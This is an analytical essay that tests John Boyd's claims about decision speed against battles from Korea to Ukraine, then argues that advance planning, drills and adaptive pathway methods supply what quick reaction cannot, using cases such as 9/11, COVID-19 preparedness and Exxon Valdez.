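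Dave Lyle, an Air Force navigator, goes further in Armed Forces Journal's *Looped back in* (2011), a reply to two retired Army colonels who had proposed dropping the loop. He argues that they attacked the simple circle, whereas Boyd's full drawing describes how anything adapts. He sees the same basic process in slime moulds and in negotiations between states. Some of Boyd's defenders, he says, would find abandoning the loop as absurd as a cell biologist renouncing respiration.

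Lyle concedes more than intended by comparing Boyd's loop to respiration. Respiration goes on in both healthy and dying cells, so a biologist can't use it to explain why one cell outlived another. If winners and losers both run through Boyd's loop, the loop alone doesn't explain who won. It can still be a useful guide, because it reminds a commander to ask what the enemy expects and how old his own information is. But anyone who defends the theory this way can't also cite the fall of France as proof of it.

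In *The Blind Strategist*, his book attacking Boyd, Stephen Robinson asks whether a slower loop with accurate information might beat a faster one without it. Mark Peters replies in a review that modern sensors may allow a side to be both faster and more accurate. That may be true, but Peters doesn't address the case that would test the theory, in which a side has to choose between speed and accuracy.

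### What a fair test would need

To test the claim about speed, a researcher would first choose a level of command and an interval to measure, such as the time from an enemy's move to the first countermove that hindered him. The times would come from logs kept during the fighting. The sample would include every battle of a certain size in a certain period, because a list of famous victories leaves out the fast sides that lost. Boyd's three examples were all famous victories: Korea, the Israeli raid on Entebbe and, as Slightly East of New (2010) lists it, the blitzkrieg against the "Maginot Line mentality" of 1940. A fair sample would also include the German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, which moved faster than its opponent for months but lost the war. Even Greenwood and Hoffman, who think Boyd's ideas about tempo are sound, accept that his choice of cases was somewhat biased.

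The researcher would then have to separate speed from the other things that help an army win. Suppose the faster side won 65 of 100 battles. Before treating that as good evidence for Boyd, the researcher would have to check which side was better trained.

| | Battles | Faster side won | Better-trained side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster side was also better trained | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| Slower side was better trained | 25 | 5 | 20 |
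| All battles | 100 | 65 | 80 |

In these invented figures, the better-trained side won 80 per cent of the time whether it was faster or slower. Speed made no difference, and the faster side did well only because trained armies also tend to be quick. Real figures might show that speed does matter, but a researcher who counted only the 65 victories could not tell.

To test Boyd's own mechanism, a researcher would also have to show that the loser's orders rested on an out-of-date picture of the situation, and that confusion came before the collapse. The order matters because any army that loses badly is confused afterwards.

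### Korea

The US Air Force credited F-86 pilots in Korea with shooting down 792 MiG-15s while losing 78 of their own aircraft in air combat, a ratio of about ten to one. This was puzzling because the MiG could climb faster and fly higher. Boyd attributed the margin to the F-86's bubble canopy, which let the pilot see more of the sky, and its hydraulic controls, which let him switch from one manoeuvre to another with less effort. Beakley describes how the two worked together. The American saw a MiG coming up behind him in time to roll and turn towards it, then rolled back the other way. The MiG couldn't follow the second roll as quickly, and each reversal left it pointing further in the wrong direction.

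Later estimates of the ratio are much lower. Pilots overcount their victories because a smoking aircraft may still get home. MiGs also probably shot down some of the F-86s whose losses the Air Force attributed to other causes. In 2008 John Stillion and Scott Perdue, analysts at the RAND Corporation, estimated the ratio at about 1.8 to 1 overall and 1.3 to 1 against Soviet pilots.

Comparing those two figures helps separate the effect of the aircraft from that of the pilots. Soviet, Chinese and North Korean pilots flew the same MiG. If the Americans did better against the Chinese and North Koreans, it was mostly because of skill, since many of those pilots went into combat with little time in jets. Differences in canopy and controls can account for only part of the remaining American advantage. Even 1.3 to 1 isn't a clean measure of their effect, because Soviet pilots often had orders to attack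 bombers, which they could carry out without fighting an F-86.

The view from the F-86's cockpit may have mattered for a simpler reason than the one Boyd gave. Beakley mentions that most of the pilots shot down over Vietnam never saw the aircraft that hit them, so their attackers did not win by confusing them with unexpected moves. If Korea was similar, the F-86's canopy saved lives by letting the pilot see attacks coming, and the pilots' OODA loops competed only in the minority of fights in which both pilots knew about each other.

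Boyd knew that people had questioned the Korean data. Spiller wrote that classified information apparently cast doubt on it and that Boyd had discounted this information. Beside this passage, Boyd noted that he had been referring to the University of Chicago's work on the war. He had little combat experience of his own to set against such studies. Hankins points out that he flew only as a wingman in Korea and never had the opportunity to fire at a MiG. Beakley thinks this is unimportant, since luck and assignments decide who meets the enemy, and he says that Boyd used Korea only as an example he knew well. If Korea was only an example, the lower ratio does not refute Boyd's theory, but Korea no longer supports it either.

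### Entebbe and the fall of France

Hijackers took an airliner to Entebbe airport in Uganda in late June 1976. On the night of 3 July, Israeli commandos landed there and freed about a hundred hostages in less than an hour. They could move that quickly because they had planned the raid in the days before, studying the layout of the terminal, questioning hostages whom the hijackers had released, and practising on a model of the building. The guards had no time to respond, but such a short raid can't show whether a quicker side wears down an enemy who survives the first shock.

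France in 1940 is a much bigger case and the best one Boyd had. Germany attacked on 10 May. Its main armoured force came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, crossed the river Meuse around Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German military historian, shows in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that the Allies had more tanks and more guns, so size and equipment do not explain the result.

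On the evening of 13 May, the French divisional commander at Sedan began to organise a counter-attack with tanks and infantry. By the time they went forward the next morning, German tanks had started to cross the river on a new bridge. The French had trained for battles in which headquarters arranged each move with care, and they had expected the Germans to spend days bringing up artillery before trying to cross. The French order made sense for the situation that evening but was out of date by the time the troops carried it out, which is very close to what Boyd described.

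The rival explanation is that the Allied armies were in the wrong place. Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, had sent his best mobile troops into Belgium and his main reserve, the Seventh Army, towards the Netherlands. The troops at Sedan were largely older reservists. When Churchill asked on 16 May where the French strategic reserve was, Gamelin told him that there was none. The Allied advance into Belgium was quick and roughly on schedule, so the problem was its direction. Boyd's phrase about a Maginot Line mentality doesn't fit an army that had just left its defences to rush forward.

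Chance also played a part, because the German columns had jammed the few roads in the Ardennes for many kilometres, and Allied bombers could have done them great damage. The German high command knew the risk. In *Strange Victory*, the American historian Ernest May describes how its officers played the campaign through as a war game that winter, with an intelligence officer, Ulrich Liss, playing the Allied commander. Liss played him as slow to react, based on what he had learned about the French. The plan therefore included a correct estimate of how long the enemy would take to respond.

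Frieser's account partly supports both deliberate planning and fast adaptation. The plan got the tanks to the Meuse. Heinz Guderian and other commanders then advanced faster than their superiors wanted, despite several orders to stop. Speed at Sedan gave the Germans a bridgehead, which led to the fall of France because Gamelin had no reserves left to attack it. Even a slow French army might have survived if it had kept the Seventh Army in reserve.

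### The German generals

Robinson's most serious charge is based on the fact that much of what Boyd believed about the 1940 campaign came from the German generals who won it. After the war, generals such as Guderian, Erich von Manstein and Franz Halder wrote accounts that blamed Hitler for the failures and took credit for the successes. Liddell Hart, who interviewed some of them, encouraged those who would say that they had learned from him. Robinson argues that Boyd built a theory on this material and had a chance to learn it was wrong in 1979 and 1980, when two former German generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, came to conferences in the United States. Boyd, Lind and their friends questioned them about mission tactics, blitzkrieg, and maneuver against attrition, and their answers contradicted much of what the questioners believed. According to Robinson, Boyd ignored the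 answers and went on misleading his audiences.

Brown concedes that the historical chapters are the strongest part of Robinson's book and that the interviews raise "entirely valid questions". He defends Boyd by arguing that Robinson judges the lectures by a 1978 version of "Patterns of Conflict", which predates the interviews, so Robinson can't show that Boyd refused to change his mind after them. Many of the surviving slide versions are later.

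Brown's reply rebuts the accusation of deceit, because Robinson claimed to know Boyd's motives without looking at most of the papers that might reveal them. It defends the theory less well. Brown acknowledges in a footnote that Robinson did use the 1986 slides, though not the recordings. He also points to the later versions but doesn't produce one in which Boyd altered an argument because of what Balck and Mellenthin had told him. Boyd's low opinion of Liddell Hart doesn't settle the matter either, because Boyd still believed a German general whom Liddell Hart had interviewed. In 1989, Boyd told Marine officers that he didn't much recommend Liddell Hart's *Strategy*, but he used Liddell Hart's interview with Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt and called it one of the few good things he had found.

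Part of the charge holds up, since Boyd's evidence for the German part of his theory was poor and he should have treated it with more suspicion. A reviewer in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist* replies that German warfare from the Prussian kings to the panzer generals did illustrate most of Boyd's ideas, including the use of speed and surprise to disrupt an enemy. For 1940, the reviewer has some support that doesn't depend on memoirs. Frieser worked from the war diaries of German units, and he also found that commanders at the Meuse acted quickly and without waiting for orders. So Boyd may have been right about Sedan even though he relied on witnesses he shouldn't have trusted. There is usually no such second source for claims about what German officers thought or why Germany's enemies lost heart.

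### The Gulf War of 1991

In February 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in a ground campaign of 100 hours, and tens of thousands of Iraqis surrendered. Boyd's admirers saw his theory at work. Charles Krulak, then Commandant of the Marine Corps, wrote after Boyd's death in 1997 that Boyd had been an architect of the victory. Lyle reports that others give Boyd direct credit because he often visited Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, and because Pentagon spokesmen talked of getting inside the enemy's decision loop. Such claims are hard to check because generals often say they have read things they have not, and the historian Ronald Spector, quoted by Commoncog, thought it would be years before anyone could properly assess them.

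Even if Boyd did influence the plan, that isn't evidence that speed won the war. The ground attack came after more than five months of build-up and more than five weeks of bombing. During the bombing, two army corps took weeks to move far to the west, where the Iraqis did not expect them, while Marines on ships off Kuwait threatened a landing that never took place. Iraq's commanders were badly mistaken about where the attack would come, much as Boyd would have wanted, but this was because coalition aircraft had kept them from seeing the movement, which was also well hidden.

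The surrenders are also hard to interpret. Boyd listed large numbers of prisoners among the signs that an enemy is collapsing. But many Iraqi conscripts were short of food and water during the bombing, and many had deserted before the ground attack began. Those who remained might have surrendered as readily to a slow army as to a fast one.

According to Peters, Robinson thinks the 1991 Gulf War was not maneuver warfare at all, because General Norman Schwarzkopf set out to destroy the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, and kept command centralised. Peters objects that Robinson counts any attempt to destroy an enemy force as attrition, however it is done, and leaves out the air campaign. They are partly arguing about a definition, and the war is a weak test of the theory if its supporters and critics can both claim it as an example.

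In one episode of the campaign, the attackers' speed upset their own side's plan. Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, the general who had asked for the new tactics course at the Marines' school, argue in *The Generals' War* (1995) that the Marines broke into Kuwait much faster than planners had expected and pushed the Iraqis north before the two corps in the west could cut off their retreat. Part of the Republican Guard escaped.

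### What size and technology leave unexplained

In *Military Power* (2004), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle began by examining the usual explanations for who wins battles. In wars since 1900, the side with the larger population, economy or army won only slightly more than half the time. Better weapons were also a poor predictor of victory. So a great deal depends on something other than size and technology, and Boyd's followers could reasonably hope that it is the ability to adapt.

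Biddle explains results in battle by how armies use their forces. Since about 1917, soldiers in the open within range of modern weapons have been likely to die. Armies that cope well with this firepower disperse, use cover, move in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy, and combine infantry, tanks and artillery. In defence, they place troops in depth and keep a large reserve. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. They are difficult, and many armies never learn them.

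He then looked for battles in which the usual answers predict the wrong result. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines, though neither side's technology had changed enough to end the deadlock of the trenches. The British had too many men in front and too little behind. In July 1944 British armour attacked near Caen in Operation Goodwood, with many more tanks than the defenders and an enormous air bombardment. The German defence was deep, and the attack stopped after about ten kilometres.

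His third case was the 1991 Gulf War. In his 1996 article *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle calculated that fewer than one in every 3,000 coalition soldiers was killed, less than a twentieth of the German rate in France. Parts of the Republican Guard did not collapse in confusion but turned to face the attack from the west and fought. They still lost almost everything and destroyed very little. At the battle of 73 Easting, they had piled sand around their tanks, which revealed their positions, and had posted no proper lookouts. The Americans had thermal sights that could see through a sandstorm. In Biddle's computer simulations of the battle, American losses rose steeply if the Iraqis avoided their mistakes or if the Americans had no thermal sights, so neither skill nor technology alone would have kept losses so low.

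This is awkward for Boyd in two ways. The Iraqis at 73 Easting lost because of how they had dug in, and quicker decisions by their commanders wouldn't have fixed their positions. Biddle also argues that attackers often have to go slowly, because troops who rush give up cover and outrun their artillery. His results do support Boyd's view that small units need to act on their own judgement, because nobody can direct scattered groups of soldiers from a headquarters. But Biddle did not measure tempo, so he hasn't shown that it is unimportant. Much of the outcome in his figures could be due to skill, and quick adaptation is only one of the skills that might be responsible.

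### Ukraine

Greenwood and Hoffman call war a competition in learning and adaptation, and give the war in Ukraine as their example. That war is the closest thing to a measured case of such competition. Both sides use large numbers of small drones, and pilots steer many of them by radio while watching through the drone's camera. Each side jams the other's radio links, or the satellite signals that tell a weapon where it is. Engineers respond by changing the frequency or the software, and the other side then changes its jamming.

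There are figures for some of these cycles. In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, told a committee of the US Congress that about 70 per cent of Excalibur artillery shells, which are guided by satellite signals, hit their targets when the Ukrainians first fired them. Six weeks later only 6 per cent did, because the Russians had adapted their jamming. Patt said a new weapon's usefulness peaks for about two weeks. Ukrainian assessments that the *Washington Post* described in May 2024 have Excalibur's accuracy falling over several months of 2023. The two accounts agree that the shell lost its accuracy, but their timescales differ several-fold, so even here it is hard to decide how to measure the length of a cycle.

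Other countermeasures took much longer. In early 2024 Russian units began to use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable in place of a radio link, so there was no radio signal to jam. Ukraine had its own, but its units did not have them in large numbers until 2025. In the meantime these drones helped the Russians cut the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, and in March 2025 Ukraine lost nearly all the ground it held there. Besides the better drone, Russia had more troops, including several thousand North Koreans, and the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for some days just as the last Russian attack began.

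The war in Ukraine as a whole doesn't support a simple rule. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, argued in 2024 that Ukraine had been quicker to adapt at the front, through small workshops and units that dealt with each other directly, while Russia had become better at spreading a successful change through its whole army and industry. If he is right, each side was faster at a different level. Russia advanced in both 2024 and 2025, taking less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory each year and suffering very heavy casualties. Perhaps Ukraine would have lost far more land if it had adapted more slowly, but there is no comparable case to test this against.

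Biddle has explained the larger movements of the front the same way he explained earlier battles. In September 2022 the Ukrainians retook thousands of square kilometres near Kharkiv in a few weeks, because the Russians held the line thinly and had few reserves behind it. Ukraine's army was no slower in the summer of 2023, but it gained very little when it attacked in the south with new Western tanks, because the Russians had spent the winter and spring laying minefields and digging several lines of trenches.

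An episode early in 2026 comes closer to a fair test, because we know when the disruption began without having to infer it from the result. Russian units had been using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to send orders and fly drones. At the start of February, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government shut off terminals that Ukraine had not registered, and the Russian units lost much of their ability to see and to communicate with one another. The news agency AFP calculated from the maps of the Institute for the Study of War that Ukrainian troops retook about 200 square kilometres in the south within five days in mid-February. That was their fastest advance since 2023, and the institute thought they had probably taken advantage of the shutdown. But the Russian government was also slowing down Telegram, a messaging service its own soldiers relied on, so Russia caused some of the communication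 problems itself.

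## What advance planning supplies that speed does not

When Russian units lost Starlink in February 2026, noticing sooner would have done them little good, because nobody can put a rival satellite network into orbit in a week. However quickly a side reacts, it can only use what already exists, and some useful things take much longer to arrange than an emergency lasts.

### Five things that quick staff cannot improvise

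Suppose the staff of a riverside hospital see every change in the river gauge immediately and agree what to do within ten minutes. At 22:00 they receive a forecast that water will enter the building at 06:00. They have 180 patients to move.

The hospital's generators stand in the basement. Moving them upstairs would have taken four months and getting flood doors delivered would have taken six weeks, so the staff can't do either at 22:00. Some famous fast responses also depended on preparation that took a long time. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first volunteer received a dose nine weeks later. It could move that quickly because scientists working on the related MERS virus had learned years earlier how to hold the spike protein in the shape that produces useful antibodies.

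A nursing home downstream has to move its residents on the same night. Its manager and the hospital's manager both know about 40 free beds in a clinic on the hill. The telephone network fails at midnight, each manager sends 30 people to the clinic, and 60 arrive for the 40 beds. Both managers chose sensibly and quickly. Boyd's common outlook would only have made them more likely to pick the same clinic. If they had agreed in the summer that the nursing home would use a school in the next valley, they would have avoided the clash without having to communicate that night.

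The hospital's staff also have to choose a road. The valley road is shorter, but whether it stays open until 02:00 depends on the height of two bridges and how fast a side stream fills. An engineer could work that out in three weeks, but nurses couldn't work it out by discussing it for an hour.

Klein's fire officers may have done much of their analysis before anyone was watching, which could explain why they seemed to manage without it. *Concepts for intuitive and abbreviated planning procedures* (Bryant, 2005), a review for the Canadian defence department, describes Emilie Roth's study of nuclear power station crews in simulated emergencies. The crews watched their instruments until they recognised what was happening, much as the fire officers did, but they also applied responses they had prepared beforehand. Bryant concludes that their intuitive decisions seem to have depended on this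 earlier analysis. He suggests that researchers have found so much intuition partly because of which stage of the process they studied.

The hospital has six ambulances. Buses could carry the patients who can walk, but they belong to a private company, and only the mayor, who is on an overnight flight, may requisition them. A night manager authorized in advance could send for them at 22:10. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the islands. His colleagues knew within minutes that it was false, but the correction reached phones 38 minutes after the warning. The agency had not prepared a message for withdrawing an alert, and its staff consulted the federal government about which kind was appropriate.

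Twelve patients on the fourth floor depend on ventilators, and one team has to carry them all downstairs. A team that has never done this takes 25 minutes per patient, or five hours in all. After several drills, the same people take nine minutes per patient and finish in under two hours. Quicker decisions would not save those three hours, because the team already decides in ten minutes.

### New York after 11 September 2001

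Terrorists attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 and again in 2001, which allows a rough comparison of the same buildings before and after preparation. After the 1993 bombing, many people spent hours coming down dark, smoky stairs. The Port Authority, which owned the towers, then installed emergency lighting and luminous markings, appointed fire wardens and held drills. *Strength of a City*, a Social Science Research Council essay, credits planning, training and what people had learned in 1993 with helping the occupants respond sensibly in 2001, when they had little idea what was happening. Federal investigators estimated that about 99 per cent of the people below the floors struck by the aircraft survived.

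Drills were not the only reason so many people survived. The towers were less than half full that morning, and the investigators calculated that about 14,000 people might have died if they had been full, because the stairs could not have carried everyone down in time. About half the survivors had never used those stairs. Part of the prepared response also did harm. After the first aircraft hit the North Tower, an announcement in the South Tower told people that their building was safe and they could go back to their offices. This was reasonable advice for a fire in the other tower, but the second aircraft hit the South Tower a few minutes later.

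The city lost its emergency operations centre on the same day. The $13 million centre was on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, beside a target that terrorists had already bombed, and the city had no backup site. Staff evacuated the centre after the attack, and the building collapsed late that afternoon.

CTG, a research centre on government technology at the University at Albany, records that the city set up a substitute on Pier 92, on the Hudson, within 72 hours. The official in charge had earlier led the city's work on the year-2000 computer problem. Rudolph Giuliani, then the mayor, told the 9/11 Commission that the city chose the pier because it was about to hold a biological-attack drill there on 12 September. So the quick recovery was partly due to luck and partly due to officials already preparing for a different disaster.

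That preparation was useful again within weeks, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax. The host who introduced Rotanz (2002), a city emergency official, at a conference credited him with setting up citywide symptom monitoring and a process for distributing medicine in an emergency, and said both had helped New York handle the letters. Hosts tend to be generous when introducing speakers, and CTG's account also comes from an introduction. But the exercise planned for the pier is separate evidence that the city was working on the problem before the letters arrived.

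Much of the response was unplanned. Ferry and tug crews largely improvised the evacuation of hundreds of thousands of people from Lower Manhattan by boat that day. Kendra and Wachtendorf, in *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, call advance planning the "backbone" of disaster response and say creativity allows people to adapt it. The crews fit this description, since they were professionals who knew the harbour and often one another. The operations centre does too, because the city lost a room and its equipment but kept most of the people who had worked there. But this is one city, and we can't tell how well New York would have recovered without its earlier planning.

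### Planning faster without planning less

A commander might still object that planning takes up time he could use to act. In many armies, the standard procedure is for staffs to develop several courses of action, compare them against a list of criteria and choose the best. Bryant describes an alternative that Klein and his colleagues developed, the recognition planning model. The commander proposes one course of action early, and the staff test and correct it by imagining it carried out, much as Klein's fire officers did.

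In 2003 a US Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth gave a makeshift brigade staff of retired and serving officers two days' training in this model, then five days of exercises. The participants estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that planning with the model took at least 30 per cent less time than the standard procedure. Some felt that they had rushed their analysis of the mission to get to a course of action.

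Thunholm (2006), in *The Planning Under Time pressure model*, reports two experiments with a Swedish version. Officers who used it planned significantly faster than those who used the standard Swedish model. Their plans were about as good in one experiment and better in the other. They rated the new model 5.1 as a method for realistic conditions and the old one 2.7. About 90 per cent settled on a course of action before the procedure called for a decision. Thunholm designed the model he tested, and his slides don't give the number of participants or the size of the differences in quality. Still, the results count against the idea that comparing several options reliably produces a better plan.

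The trials compared two ways of planning and did not test whether anyone can do without a plan. In Thunholm's model the staff still simulate the operation, then prepare contingency plans and list what they need to find out. They save time mainly by not working up options that the commander will reject. The method also depends on the commander having seen something similar before. *The 7-Step Model*, a 2004 US Army monograph, recommends that the Army adopt the recognition model but keep teaching junior leaders the deliberate one, because the Army promotes people into posts where they lack experience and may face enemies who use unfamiliar tactics. According to Wallin, in *Rethinking military planning*, the Swedish model is used mainly at the lower tactical levels. Officers there meet similar problems often enough to recognise them.

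### Companies in fast-moving markets

Company executives face the same choice when a market changes quickly. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied eight microcomputer makers in 1984 and 1985. She and her assistants interviewed every member of each top management team and reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. Four firms took between six weeks and four months to make such decisions, and the other four took between six and 18 months. Eisenhardt gives the averages as 2.8 and 14 months, but the durations she lists average 2.4 and 12, a difference that doesn't affect her argument.

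Earlier research had led Eisenhardt to expect that the fast firms would use less information, but they often used more. Their executives followed orders, cash, stock, engineering schedules and competitors' moves by the day or week, and held an average of 2.5 regular operations meetings a week. The slow firms had fewer such figures, and one of them, which she calls Omicron, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. Eisenhardt concludes that current information speeds up decisions and forecasts do not. But one of her fast firms, which she calls Zap, acted on a forecast when it began to look for a partner because its computer model predicted a cash shortage. That forecast looked only a short way ahead and started from up-to-date figures.

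The fast firms also prepared alternatives. Zap negotiated with several possible partners while arranging bank credit and considering a sale of shares. When its first choice withdrew, Zap's president quickly reached a deal with the second. Its executives also set milestones that would trigger the share sale later. Executives at another fast firm, Triumph, worked out how to manage the worst result of each major decision, which one of them called "knowing your way out". Presidential, a slow firm, explored a single product for nine months. When that fell through, its executives needed five more months to find another.

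The fast firms generally did better afterwards, and one of the slow ones went bankrupt. Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance tenuous. She drew her propositions from the same eight firms that support them. A company may also decide slowly because it is already in trouble and its executives are quarrelling. Her account of how the fast firms worked is stronger evidence than the sales figures.

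*Learning to plan and planning to learn* (Brews and Hunt, 1999), a much larger survey covering 656 firms, found similar results. It tested two schools of thought, one favouring formal plans and the other incrementalism, which means taking small steps and adjusting as results come in. Good planning included both, especially in unstable environments. Firms in unstable markets needed formal plans as much as other firms did, but they had better planning skills and changed their plans more readily. Formal planning showed no link with firms' results until they had done it for at least four years, so planning skill itself takes years to build. The survey can't show that planning caused the better results, because successful firms can more easily afford planners.

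A formal plan on its own seems to be worth little. In one comparison, *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (1994) found no significant difference in return on capital between 70 companies that regularly developed a formal corporate plan and 43 that did not. But the comparison doesn't distinguish a plan that managers revise every month from one that nobody opens, and that difference may be what matters.

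### How plans fail

The British government entered the COVID-19 pandemic with a strategy written in 2011 for influenza. The strategy assumed that officials couldn't stop a new virus from spreading and would mostly have to cope with the consequences. The official inquiry into the pandemic concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that the government had virtually abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived. South Korea had suffered an outbreak of MERS in 2015 and afterwards changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval. Its officials hadn't forecast COVID-19 either, but they had removed a delay that would matter for almost any new virus.

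A plan can also convince people that they have a capability they have only described. Alyeska, the company that ran the oil terminal at Valdez, Alaska, planned to get equipment to a spill in about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground on 24 March 1989, the company's response barge was out of service for repairs, workers had to find and load the equipment, and the barge reached the ship about 14 hours after the accident. Practising the loading that month would have shown that five hours was unrealistic. The American sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents", which organisations write to persuade others that they have a danger under control.

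Rehearsal helps only if people act on the results. In October 2016 British officials held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic, which showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Comparing countries is one way to test whether national preparation works. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. Both then reported far more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries with lower scores, and several early studies found that higher scores were not associated with fewer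 deaths.

Those studies relied on reported deaths, which depend on how old a population is and on how many deaths its doctors identify. If infection killed 5 per cent of people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, a country with more people over 65 would have more deaths than a younger country of the same size, even if the same share of each age group were infected.

| | Well-prepared country | Poorly prepared country |
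|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 3% |
| Share of people infected | 10% | 30% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 108 | 74 |
| Share of those deaths recorded | All | One in four |
| Reported deaths per 100,000 | 108 | 19 |

The first country kept its infection rate to a third of the other's, yet its reported death rate is almost six times as high. Rich countries tend to have older populations, better records and higher preparedness scores, so a simple comparison can make preparation look useless or even harmful.

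Two later studies dealt with these problems and reached different conclusions. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators published an analysis of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, using estimates of all infections and deaths, including unreported ones, up to September 2021. Differences in age explained about 47 per cent of the variation in how often infection killed people. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the risk of dying once infected, but countries with higher trust in government and in other people tended to have fewer infections.

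Jorge Ledesma and colleagues replied in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They adjusted excess deaths, the number above what a country would normally expect, for age and found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. But the association appeared with one institute's estimates and not with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Several of the researchers had also worked on the index. Their study shows that the early comparisons were unfair tests of preparation, but it doesn't establish that preparation as the index measures it saved many lives.

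The index mostly measures what a country has, such as laboratories, laws and plans. It can't predict whether officials will use them in time. The United States had some of the best laboratories in the world, but the first test its public health agency distributed, in February 2020, was faulty, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month.

### Preparing for the plan to be wrong

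RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990, when the Soviet threat the Army had planned for was disappearing. James Dewar later set out the method in a book. Planners start with an existing plan and identify its assumptions. The hospital's flood plan, for instance, might depend on the neighbouring county lending its ambulances.

| Step | For the hospital |
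|---|---|
| Find the assumptions on which the plan depends | Twenty ambulances will come from the next county |
| Ask which of them could fail while the plan is in force | Both counties could flood on the same night |
| Choose signposts, events that would show an assumption is failing | The next county issues its own flood warning |
| Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold | The hospital helps to pay for extra ambulances there |
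| Take hedging actions, which limit the harm if it fails | The hospital fits two lorries to carry stretchers |

The method works only for assumptions that somebody thinks to write down, and the ones that everyone shares are the hardest to notice. It would probably have caught the British assumption about influenza, which was already written down. It would be less useful to staff who had never imagined that their own operations centre might be the target.

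In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and three colleagues went further with dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners using this method map a sequence of possible actions. For each action, they estimate the conditions under which it will stop meeting its aim and which other actions would still be open at that point. They then choose signposts to watch and set triggers for starting to prepare the next action, so they don't have to predict when those conditions will arrive.

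The Environment Agency's 2012 plan for flooding in London and the Thames estuary uses this approach and keeps several routes open for different amounts of sea-level rise. The Thames Barrier came into operation about thirty years after the 1953 flood that led to it, so officials can't wait until the sea rises over the present defences before they start to replace them. In 2023, after reviewing its measurements, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

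### A pathway with one trigger

The same method works for a crisis that lasts weeks. Suppose a town has 200 beds for patients with a new infection, and the number of patients doubles every seven days. The first action is to treat everyone in the existing beds, which stops working when the 201st patient arrives. The next is to open a field hospital in a sports hall.

The latest count of patients is always two days old. The council needs five days to approve the money, and workers need 14 days to fit out the hall. The field hospital therefore opens 21 days after the date to which the count refers. In 21 days the number of patients doubles three times, so the council must start when the count shows 200 ÷ 2³ = 25 patients. In general,

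trigger = C / 2^(L/D)

where C is the number of patients the existing beds can take, L is the total lead time and D is the doubling time.

| Situation | Lead time | Doubling time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 21 days | 7 days | 25 patients |
| The council approves the money in advance | 16 days | 7 days | 41 patients |
| It also stores beds and wires the hall, so fitting out takes 5 days | 7 days | 7 days | 100 patients |
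| As in the first row, but the infection spreads faster | 21 days | 5 days | 11 patients |

With 25 patients in town and 175 beds empty, the council will find it hard to justify a field hospital, because an ordinary winter outbreak might reach 25 and then fade. A count of 100 is much stronger evidence of a real emergency. The two preparations in the table, agreeing authority and buying equipment beforehand, let the council wait for better information and still act in time.

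The trigger also depends on the doubling time, which nobody knows exactly at the start. If the council sets the trigger at 25 and patient numbers double every five days, the field hospital opens when there are about 460 patients. If they double every ten days, it opens nine days before it is needed. Opening late leads to deaths, whereas opening early wastes money, so the council should probably choose a figure below 25 and recalculate it as the counts come in. Anyone who writes an emergency plan for AI has to do a similar calculation with much less idea of the doubling time.

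### Danzig's propositions

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, went furthest in planning for failed predictions in *Driving in the Dark*, which the Center for a New American Security published in 2011. The first five of its ten propositions about prediction and national security describe the problem. People can't help making predictions and acting on them, and their need for accurate predictions will always exceed their ability to make them. The Defense Department is especially attached to prediction because it buys equipment that takes decades to develop and use. Long-term threats will remain unpredictable. Planning for a range of scenarios is good practice, but the real event may still fall outside the range.

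In the other five propositions, Danzig recommends speeding up decision-making while delaying some decisions, making production more agile, favouring adaptable equipment, building more things for short-term use, and encouraging diversity and competition.

Being able to act faster lets planners decide later. A council that can open a field hospital in seven days can wait until it has 100 patients to decide, and by then it knows much more than it did at 25. Danzig applies the same reasoning to weapons. If a department needs 15 years to develop an aircraft, its officials have to guess what war will look like 15 years from now. Cutting that to five years lets them guess later and look less far ahead. This kind of speed comes from factories, contracts and trained workers, so somebody has to plan for it.

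The B-52 bomber is a good example of adaptable equipment. The US Air Force designed it after the Second World War to drop nuclear bombs from high altitude, then used it for conventional bombing in Vietnam and later to launch cruise missiles. It had spare room and lifting power, which its designers could not have justified by those later uses because they did not foresee them.

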